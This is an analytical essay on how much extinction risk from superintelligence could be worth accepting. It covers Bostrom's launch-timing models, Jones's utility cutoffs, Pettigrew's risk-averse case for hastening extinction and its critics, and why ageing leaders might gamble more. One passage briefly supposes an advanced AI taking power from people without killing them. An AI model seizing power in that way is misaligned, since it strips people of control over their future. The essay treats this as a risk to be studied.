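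Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if people could live as computer simulations. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the resources last a billion years and run down evenly, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

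On the same assumptions, delaying a launch by one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. Jones's planner, with γ = 2 and a 5% risk, needed a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points to justify the same delay. Total utilitarians should therefore accept an enormous risk if the only alternative is never to launch, but almost no risk that they could remove by waiting.

This argument assumes that the value of future lives doesn't fall with time. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, but at Jones's rate of 2% a year, a year's delay reduces the future's value by about 2%, so the delay would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. The argument also assumes that delay only postpones the future. If a less careful rival would launch in the meantime, waiting could prevent those future lives. People who care mainly about those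 already alive have more reason to hurry, because some of those people will die during the delay.

### When some futures are worse than extinction

The calculations so far treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, so a more risk-averse person always tries harder to avoid it. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that if some futures are worse than extinction, risk aversion could make extinction preferable to survival. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. He considers four futures and assigns one unit of utility to each year that a person lives in extraordinary happiness.

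| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can fund one of two charities. The first lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the second, which works towards a painless extinction, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility theory, preventing extinction is clearly better. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so donating to the first charity adds about a billion units on average.

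Pettigrew replaces expected utility with the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Pettigrew uses r(p) = pᵏ. If k is 1, this is ordinary expected utility. If k is above 1, good outcomes get less weight than their probabilities and bad outcomes get more. With k = 1.5, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally would be indifferent between seeing about 35 for certain and having an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

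This moderate level of risk aversion has a large effect when the probabilities are small. The weight on the long happy future falls from 10⁻⁵ to (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The weight on the miserable future rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly five times the weight on the happy one. Extinction prevents both, so the donor should fund the charity that hastens it. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

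Bounded utility over the value of the whole future can have a similar effect. The CARA function 1 − exp(−αx) never rises above 1, but it falls without limit as x becomes more negative. Someone who applied it to the whole future would limit how much happiness could count, but not how much misery could.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not risk averse. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. They agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured, but their attitudes to risk differ, so three would turn back and five would go on. The leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone whose choice could harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk averse, so he suggests that even a risk-neutral donor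 may have to choose extinction on their behalf.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that there are better ways to prevent a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, moving probability from the miserable future to a better one is preferable to moving the same amount to extinction. They also argue that realistic ways of causing extinction, including war and hasty AI development, could make a miserable future more likely. For example, an advanced AI might take power from people without killing them.

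They also explain the hikers differently, saying that the leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

Applying Pettigrew's rule to future people is even harder, because our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The earlier child would grow up risk averse and the later one risk seeking. Whichever child the parent has, that child's own attitude to risk would have favoured having the other. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and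 the long-run future*, argues more generally that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies.

Pettigrew's result is also sensitive to his invented numbers. At k = 1.5, it reverses if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future between two and three times as good as he assumes, or if that future is slightly more than twice as likely. But at k = 1.6, it holds even if the happy future is eight times as good. His model shows that greater risk aversion need not make people more eager to prevent extinction, but it gives no strong reason to favour extinction.

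Something similar can happen in a race. In one version of Pettigrew's miserable future, a small oligarchy enslaves almost everybody, which is roughly what some contestants may fear from a hostile rival. Such a contestant considers losing worse than a disaster that kills everyone, so its e is above 1 on the enmity scale used by Armstrong and his colleagues. It would accept extra extinction risk to avoid losing, and the more weight it gave to the worst outcome, the more risk it would accept.

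### What people's choices imply about γ

In the CRRA family, utility over consumption has an upper limit only if γ exceeds 1. Economists estimate γ from choices about work, income and insurance.

Working hours provide evidence about γ because a higher wage has two opposite effects. An hour's pay buys more, but a richer person values each extra purchase less. For a worker with no other income, the utility of an extra hour's pay is w^(1 − γ) × h^(−γ), where w is the wage and h is hours worked. If the wage doubles and hours stay fixed, this utility is unchanged when γ = 1 and halves when γ = 2. People with a γ above 1 should therefore work less when their wages rise. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, applied a more general version of this reasoning to the results of 33 studies and found an average γ of about 1. A γ above 2 would require higher wages to reduce working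 hours by more than any of the studies found.

Questions about risky jobs give higher estimates of γ. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster, Kimball and colleagues (1997) asked more than 11,000 older Americans to imagine having a job with a guaranteed income for life, and whether they would swap it for one that was equally likely to double their income or cut it by a third. About three quarters refused, which implies a γ above 2. Nearly two thirds still refused when the possible cut was only a fifth, which implies a γ above about 3.8.

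Insurance choices can imply much higher values of γ. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that American homeowners typically paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500, although fewer than 5% made a claim in a given year. For a household with $100,000 of wealth, expected utility theory can explain this only with a γ of roughly 200 or more. But a household that risk-averse would also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large, so the insurance choice probably reflects something other than the curvature of utility.

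Even without the insurance figures, estimates of γ vary too widely to settle how much risk is acceptable. Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 93% when γ is 1.01 to about 1.5% when it is 3.8. A more precise estimate would not prove that utility has a ceiling, because nobody has observed how people choose when they are a thousand times richer than today. Suppose someone's utility is logarithmic up to ten times today's average consumption and flat beyond that. They would make exactly the same choices as someone whose utility is logarithmic throughout, as long as consumption stayed below that level. Yet they would accept at most a 28% risk of death for unlimited wealth, while the other person would accept any risk short of certainty.

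Surveys about AI measure general attitudes rather than the highest risk of extinction people would accept. In the survey behind *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. In September 2026, a poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone who worries about extinction and wants slower development might accept a 5% risk once further delay no longer helped, or might refuse a risk of one in a million. To find people's cutoffs, a survey would have to describe the benefits of AI and ask for the highest probability of extinction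 they would accept in return.

### Whether γ applies to extinction

Even a perfect estimate of γ might not show how much extinction risk a person would accept. Buchak's theory separates how much someone values extra money from how much they dislike risk. Working hours mostly reflect the first, while the question about risky jobs combines the two, which may partly explain why it gives a higher γ. A person with γ = 2 who also weights probabilities with k = 1.5 would accept up to a 9.8% risk for unlimited wealth in a single step, compared with 14.3% under expected utility. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, people who follow Buchak's theory are still reckless unless their utility is bounded. With linear utility and a thousandfold prize, for example, the same weighting lowers the cutoff only from 99.9% to 99%.

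Extinction also destroys things that have little to do with anyone's own consumption, such as the lives of their children and the survival of their culture. Consider someone with Jones's bounded function who thinks that everyone's death would be twice as great a loss as their own. The largest risk they would accept for unlimited wealth falls from 14.3% to 7.7%, although γ is still 2. Goods other than wealth would raise this cutoff. If a successful AI also cured ageing, the same person might accept a much larger risk, because they could still value extra years of life when extra money would add little.

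## How longer lives change the acceptable risk

A ceiling on utility from consumption limits how good a year of life can be, but not how long a person can live. An AI that cured cancer and heart disease could therefore justify a much larger risk than one that only made people rich.

Jones describes gains in survival as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone who dies at 60 loses the same years whether the cause is a tumour or a misaligned AI. If m is the yearly hazard of dying from ordinary causes and δ is the yearly hazard of AI killing everyone, the probability of surviving T years is exp(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two hazards matters. An AI that adds half a percentage point to δ and subtracts half a point from m leaves everyone's chance of survival unchanged. This calculation ignores any extra loss from everyone dying at once.

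### Halving mortality

In Jones's one-time launch model, 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes that a successful AI halves this rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table shows the resulting risk cutoffs.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
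| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, welfare without AI is still 325. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so constant utility at the ceiling of 7 a year is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. Under 10% growth, the shortfall from that ceiling totals 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7, which leaves welfare of 458. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

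Most of the 30.4% cutoff for infinite consumption also comes from lower mortality. At that cutoff, humanity has a 69.6% chance of surviving the launch, which is 75% multiplied by 92.9%. The 75% is the ratio of the two discount rates, 1.5/2, and the 92.9% is the chance of survival at the 7.1% risk that infinite consumption would justify by itself. Lower mortality contributes 25 percentage points to the cutoff, and consumption adds only about 5.4. Even if consumption kept growing at its ordinary 2%, halving mortality would justify a risk of 25.8%.

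The curvature of utility over consumption matters much less when mortality halves. Raising γ from 2 to 3 then lowers the cutoff for 10% growth only from 29% to 26.5%, compared with a drop of more than half when mortality stays the same. The discount rate matters more. Without discounting, doubling everyone's life expectancy would justify a 50% risk, but the planner's 1% net impatience reduces that to 25%.

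### When the planner discounts less

Giving more weight to the future normally makes the planner more cautious, but it can do the opposite if AI also reduces mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate (net of births but before adding mortality) from 1% to −0.45% a year. With γ = 2, this lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality doesn't change, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves mortality. With γ = 3 and halved mortality, the cutoff rises to 91.0%.

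The negative rate means that the birth rate exceeds the rate of time preference. After adding mortality, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it. A constant flow of utility is then worth about 182 times its yearly value without AI and 2,000 times with it, so a 9% chance of the flow with AI is roughly as good as a certainty of the flow without it.

This result depends on a larger population as well as longer lives. Halving one person's mortality can at most double their expected years, which by itself justifies a risk of at most 50%. The rest comes almost entirely from the additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a population with lower mortality grows faster, and the planner counts everyone this adds as a benefit.

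Jones recognises the concern and offers a second example, in which the world lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year with or without AI. Halving mortality doubles the steady population from 100 million to 200 million, but only because each person lives twice as long. Without discounting, the cutoff is then close to 50%. Jones reasonably takes this as further evidence that longer lives can justify very high risks, but the example also suggests that cutoffs above 90% depend on valuing the creation of extra people.

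### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom considers only how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would change the life expectancy of people who are alive now. He assumes that without it, the average person would live 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

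If launching kills everyone immediately with probability x, life expectancy is the same with or without a launch when

(1 − x) × 1,400 = 40,

which gives x = 97.1%. The exact length of the longer life makes little difference, since even 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90%. A cure for ageing matters much more. If superintelligence left the underlying process alone and added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

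Bostrom uses this comparison to argue that launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but is also likely to die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical breakthrough, everyone now alive will eventually die too.

The 97% figure assumes that the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much to them as the first. Both assumptions favour launching, and Bostrom relaxes them in his later models.

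### Discounting as a ceiling

Some people care less about a year of life simply because it lies further in the future. Economists call this pure time preference. It is separate from the chance of dying before the year arrives, which the mortality rate already covers. If a person discounts at a rate ρ and has a yearly death rate m, the rest of their life is worth

1/(ρ + m)

years at full value. However low m becomes, this can never exceed 1/ρ. At a 3% discount rate, an endless life is therefore worth only 33 years, while the 40 years that people can already expect are worth 18.

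The table applies this formula to Bostrom's comparison.

| Discount rate | Value of 40 expected years | Value of 1,400 expected years | Risk cutoff | Cutoff for endless life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 28.6 | 93.3 | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32.4% | 33.3% |

A 3% discount rate thus cuts the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, and replacing 1,400 years with immortality raises it by only about one percentage point. Discounting limits the value of extra years roughly as bounded utility limits the value of extra consumption, but the limit is further above what people already have. At a 3% discount rate, unlimited life can make the rest of a person's life up to 83% more valuable, while unlimited wealth under Jones's bounded function can make a year at most a sixth better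 than it is today.

At a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today, and it is not obvious that people should discount their own lives this much. A healthy person of 130 would presumably want their next year as much as a healthy person of 30 does. Someone who rejects pure time preference for this reason needs another argument against very high cutoffs.

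### When to launch

If safety research makes AI less dangerous each year, people can wait for a lower risk, but some of them will die while waiting. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. Let r be the continuous version of that rate (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year), m₀ today's death rate of 1/40, and m₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

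p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

When the risk of launching has fallen to p*, the added safety from waiting slightly longer is exactly offset by the drawback, mainly the chance of dying of something else first. If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because further waiting achieves little. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is 3.4%, but the risk falls to that level quickly. The longest delays therefore come with fairly slow progress. If the risk starts at 80%, the best delay is zero with no progress, 14.3 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, 13.8 years at 10% and 4.6 years at 50%. In this simple model, the best launch date does not move later as time passes, because people are waiting for the risk to fall to a fixed level.

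Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life after a successful launch, and concave utility over life-years. Each row of the table adds one of these to the row above, and each column gives the best delay for a different starting risk and rate of progress.

| Model | 20%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 1% a year | 20%, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
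| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 2.6 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 2.6 years |
| With doubled quality of life | none | 6.7 years | none | 1.9 years |
| With concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 2.3 years |

Discounting delays the launch here because the main benefit, centuries of extra life, is far in the future, while an early death takes away the years people value most. The effect is largest when safety progress is slow. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

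A better quality of life has the opposite effect, because every year of waiting is a year spent living a worse life. It can also reverse the effect of discounting. When life after the launch is twice as good and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay shrinks from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at 5%, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Even an infinitely good life would not always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%. When the prize is that large, almost all that matters is the chance of reaching it, and a safer launch improves that chance. The size of the prize therefore affects when to launch much less than it affects whether to launch.

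The assumption that life becomes twice as good also needs defence. Under Jones's bounded function, wealth can make a year of life at most a sixth better, so most of the improvement would have to come from better health, youth or something else that money cannot buy today. At a 3% discount rate, the cutoff for launching now rather than never would be 72% if quality doubled, but 52% if it rose by only a sixth.

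### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To account for this, he applies a CRRA function to a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years. He sets γ = 0.26, so the value of a life grows with that total raised to the power 0.74. He bases this on studies in health economics, which typically find that the value of a life grows with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85.

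This is much less curvature than Jones assumes for consumption, and it leaves the value of a longer life unbounded. Without discounting or any change in quality, it lowers the 97.1% cutoff only to 92.8%. With 3% discounting and doubled quality, it lowers the cutoff from 72% to 61%. It also lengthens most delays, usually by less than six months, but by more than a year when the risk starts at 50% or higher and falls by 10% a year. The risk at the best launch date remains high unless safety research is quick. Starting from a 50% risk, people would launch at 20.6% if the risk fell by 10% a year, and at 4.2% if it fell by half each year.

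Someone with γ = 0.26 over life-years would refuse the coin flip but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. That seems far more risk than most people would take. The studies may be a poor guide to a single gamble between centuries of life and immediate death, even if they fit ordinary medical choices well.

Applying Jones's γ of 2 to years of life would not work, though. Immediate death leaves a person with zero further years, and the CRRA utility of zero is minus infinity when γ is 1 or more. A person with this utility function would refuse any risk of immediate death, no matter how long a life they were offered in return.

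A CARA function avoids this problem and has a ceiling. Bostrom tries one with α of about 0.004. He chose this value to match the curvature of his CRRA function at about 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, roughly what a successful launch offers. The ceiling is equivalent to 250 such years. A ceiling makes people cautious only if they are already fairly close to it, so this one hardly affects the decision. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 7.4 years, a year less than with the CRRA function.

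### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study a finished AGI. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. For about four months after that, researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate then drops to 25% for the next year, then to 5% and eventually to 2%.

If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to build AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could skip the ten-year wait, they would face a risk of about 26% at deployment, compared with 16% if they waited the ten years and then took the same pause. They would accept the extra ten percentage points because over a fifth of them would otherwise die during the wait.

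Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. Bostrom models tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so they detect very dangerous systems but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both cases if the people in charge act on the results.

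The case for hurrying to AGI depends on someone actually pausing and on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no data. He warns that a badly managed pause could become permanent or push development towards less careful states. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Killing most people to benefit a few

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a launch that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could have descendants.

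Bostrom has answered that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

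These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery but accept the gamble. They don't answer the point about descendants, which makes the gamble worse than the model implies. The same problem affects his more elaborate models, where the best launch often carries a risk of about 20%.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 argument for long delays counted future people, and his 2026 paper reaches such different conclusions because it leaves them out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations. He calls the paper a motte-and-bailey, in which an author falls back on a modest claim when criticised but leaves readers with a much bolder one. Here the modest claim would be that certain assumptions favour haste, and the bolder one that humanity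 should hurry.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of a more plausible overall view, and that he thinks it useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One defender of the approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

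A critic replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction. The critic also pointed out that earlier generations, applying Bostrom's reasoning, would have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Under the simple model, any chance above 3% would have been enough. If several generations had taken such gambles, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago.

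Even moderate concern for future people greatly lowers the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, existing people maximise their life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years. The risk is then 18.6%, and their life expectancy is about 910 years. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so if they would give up a tenth of it for the sake of future generations, they could wait until about year 20, when the risk would be only 6.3%.

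People may also want things for themselves and their families that life-years don't measure. Bostrom notes that grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents, so these wishes could roughly cancel out. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end is different and would require a separate analysis. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this omission one of the two biggest weaknesses of Bostrom's paper.

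The commentary's other criticism is that the paper ignores outcomes worse than extinction. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of misery as intense as the happiness that success would bring, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

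### Consent

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would make the trade. If someone asked them what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd, and hardly anyone would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it agrees with Bostrom's own observation about the coin flip. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

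Bostrom replies to a similar complaint by returning to the surgery comparison. A doctor can explain the likely consequences of an operation even though the patient makes the final decision, and Bostrom intends his models to inform whoever decides in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but the comparison is weaker when the people who want the operation can perform it on everyone else. Someone who would rather live out 40 ordinary years cannot opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery.

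### Longer lives without AGI

Better medicine might extend people's lives without AGI. Bostrom's simple comparison leaves this out, since it assumes that everyone who forgoes superintelligence has only 40 years left. Suppose instead that people have a probability q of reaching the same 1,400 years through other medical advances. The break-even risk then falls from 97.1% to 97.1% × (1 − q), so a 50% chance of a breakthrough would halve it. Jones's cutoff would also fall, from 29% to 4.3% with γ = 2 and 10% growth, if medicine could halve mortality immediately without AI.

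Bostrom also considers cases where mortality falls before the launch. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, fewer of them would die during a 50-year wait for a safer AI than would die during a ten-year wait now. He also models a sudden fall in mortality to 1/1,400 once AGI is available but before anyone deploys it. If AGI is available immediately at a 50% risk, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%.

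Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. His main results therefore assume that no breakthrough will happen. He considers a large, rapid fall in mortality unlikely, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, and adds that it could come from AI systems less capable than AGI. That last possibility seems especially important to us because, if such systems can extend people's lives at little risk of extinction, people can get part of the prize first and wait longer for the rest.

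## Why an ageing leader may accept more risk than the public

A 25-year-old can wait 20 years for a safer AI and still have most of a normal life ahead, but a 72-year-old who waits that long will probably be dead. The presidents of Russia and China are both in their seventies. If a leader of that age decides when a country launches superintelligence, the best choice for the leader may be bad for most of the people it puts at risk.

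### The argument

An old leader would lose fewer years of life in a catastrophe than most people would, and would gain more years if AI ended ageing. Waiting for a safer launch is also less attractive to the leader, who may not live that long.

Suppose everyone discounts future years at 3%, each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant until the launch, and success gives everyone another 1,400 years on average, as Bostrom assumes. A man in his early seventies has about 12 years left.

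| Expected years left | Discounted value of those years | Discounted value after success | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 34% |
| 40 | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 73% |

If the only alternative is never to launch, any risk between 44% and 73% would be worth taking for the leader but not for the average citizen. Making utility concave in life-years lowers all three cutoffs (to 27%, 35% and 62% with γ = 0.26) but barely narrows the gap between the leader and the average citizen.

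If waiting makes AI safer, the leader also wants to launch sooner. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with 60 years left does best to wait almost 15 years, until the risk is about 10%. Someone with 40 years left should wait 11 years, until it is 15%. The leader should wait less than three years and launch at a risk of 38%, because a 15-year wait would leave them only a 29% chance of being alive for the launch.

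Bostrom describes the same conflict more broadly. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that many social planners give extra weight to the worst off, which would be a reason to launch earlier than if everyone's interests counted equally. A head of state may be old enough to want an earlier launch, but is rarely poor or miserable.

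He also considers the opposite bias, toward delay. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never happen. An elderly leader would be less likely to put it off forever.

### Which assumptions produce the result

Most of the difference between old and young comes from discounting. Without it, the cutoffs are 96% for someone with 60 years left, 97% with 40 and 99% with 12. Everyone then gains more than 1,300 years from success, so it hardly matters how many years they had left. At a 3% discount rate, the prize is worth no more than about 33 years, so it matters a lot whether someone is risking 21 discounted years or nine.

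Any other limit on the prize would have a similar effect, so the argument doesn't require immortality or anything close to it. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the cutoffs without discounting would be 25% for someone with 60 years left and 63% for someone with 12.

A constant yearly chance of dying is unrealistic, because the risk rises with age. If everyone instead knew they would live for exactly the expected number of years, then at a 3% discount rate the cutoff would fall to 15% for someone with 60 years left, but only to 69% for someone with 12. Real lives fall between these two extremes, so the table above probably understates the disagreement between old and young.

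The most doubtful assumption is that rejuvenation arrives immediately. Even a superintelligence might need years to develop treatments, test them and repair the damage of old age, and the leader could die first. The next table assumes that a successful launch does not change death rates until the treatment is ready.

| Time from launch to treatment | 60 years left | 40 years left | 12 years left |
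|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 44% | 73% |
| 10 years | 25% | 31% | 46% |
| 20 years | 17% | 21% | 22% |
| 30 years | 11% | 13% | 8% |

With a 20-year wait for treatment, the leader would accept about the same risk as an average citizen. With a 30-year wait, the leader would be the most cautious of the three, because someone with 12 expected years left has only an 8% chance of living that long. An old leader therefore has a special reason to gamble only if they expect the treatment within a decade or two of the launch. Leaders might also get it before everyone else. If the leader had to wait ten years and the public 20, the leader's cutoff would be 46% and the public's 21%.

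### Selfish and unselfish decision-makers

Bostrom cites a simple model from 2021 in which selfish actors accept more risk even without discounting. All that counts in this model is the chance of eventually reaching a good outcome. Each year there is a constant chance, h, that something other than AI destroys humanity. A successful superintelligence removes that danger, and the risk of launching one falls at a rate r. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

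h/(h + r).

If h is 0.1% and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. But most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's, and each of these is easier to destroy than the whole species. A government that feared nuclear war might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, and would then accept a launch risk of about 9%. By the same formula, a leader who wanted only to be alive for the good outcome and had a 1 in 12 chance of dying each year would accept a launch risk of 44%.

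Sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire. Suppose the technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%. The government that feared war would now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. The technique makes things worse only if the government would otherwise have waited a long time. If the risk was going to fall by 10% a year anyway, the government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9%, so the technique would have made the launch slightly safer.

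In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner examine why selfish people might be careless about extinction. When purely selfish people consider a benefit a year away, they multiply its value by

(1 − m)(1 − M),

where m is their own yearly chance of dying and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. Swapping m and M changes nothing, so these people treat everyone's death exactly like their own.

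An old leader already has a high yearly risk of death, so an increase in the risk of extinction makes less difference to how long they can expect to live. If AI added one percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction, the leader's remaining life expectancy would fall from 12 years to 10.7. For someone who could otherwise expect to live another 60 years, it would fall to 37.5.

People who care about their whole family line, and expect a birth to replace every death, discount only for M, not m. If M was originally 0.1%, the extra percentage point cuts their family's expected future from 1,000 years to 91.

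The paradox in the title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely also become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that convincing people that a particular measure would reduce the risk could overcome this.

The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described a related "dead-anyway" effect in 1996. People who are likely to die soon will pay more for a given reduction in their risk of death, because they will probably never use the money they keep. This might make an old leader more willing to spend a fortune on AGI, although the effect is weaker if the leader wants to leave money to their children. The effect doesn't change the cutoffs above, because in those cases the leader gives up a chance of survival rather than money.

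### Reasons for an old leader to be cautious

Few leaders are purely selfish. If a leader with 12 years left cares as much about one grandchild, who has 60 years left, as about themselves, the leader's cutoff falls from 73% to 54%. More grandchildren would bring it closer to 34%, but never below that, because the grandchildren would also benefit from a cure for ageing.

Concern for legacy could lower the cutoff much further. Extinction would destroy a leader's country, reputation and life's work, and a successful AI might do little to improve them. If these things matter ten times as much to the leader as the rest of their life, and success leaves all three unchanged, the cutoff is 20%. But a leader who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence may be willing to accept more risk. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the personal reasons people might have to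 hurry.

Leaders also tend to live well already. If a successful AI doubled the quality of an average citizen's life but did nothing for the leader's, the citizen's cutoff would rise from 44% to 72%, almost the same as the leader's 73%. The citizen's gain in quality of life would roughly offset the effect of the leader's age.

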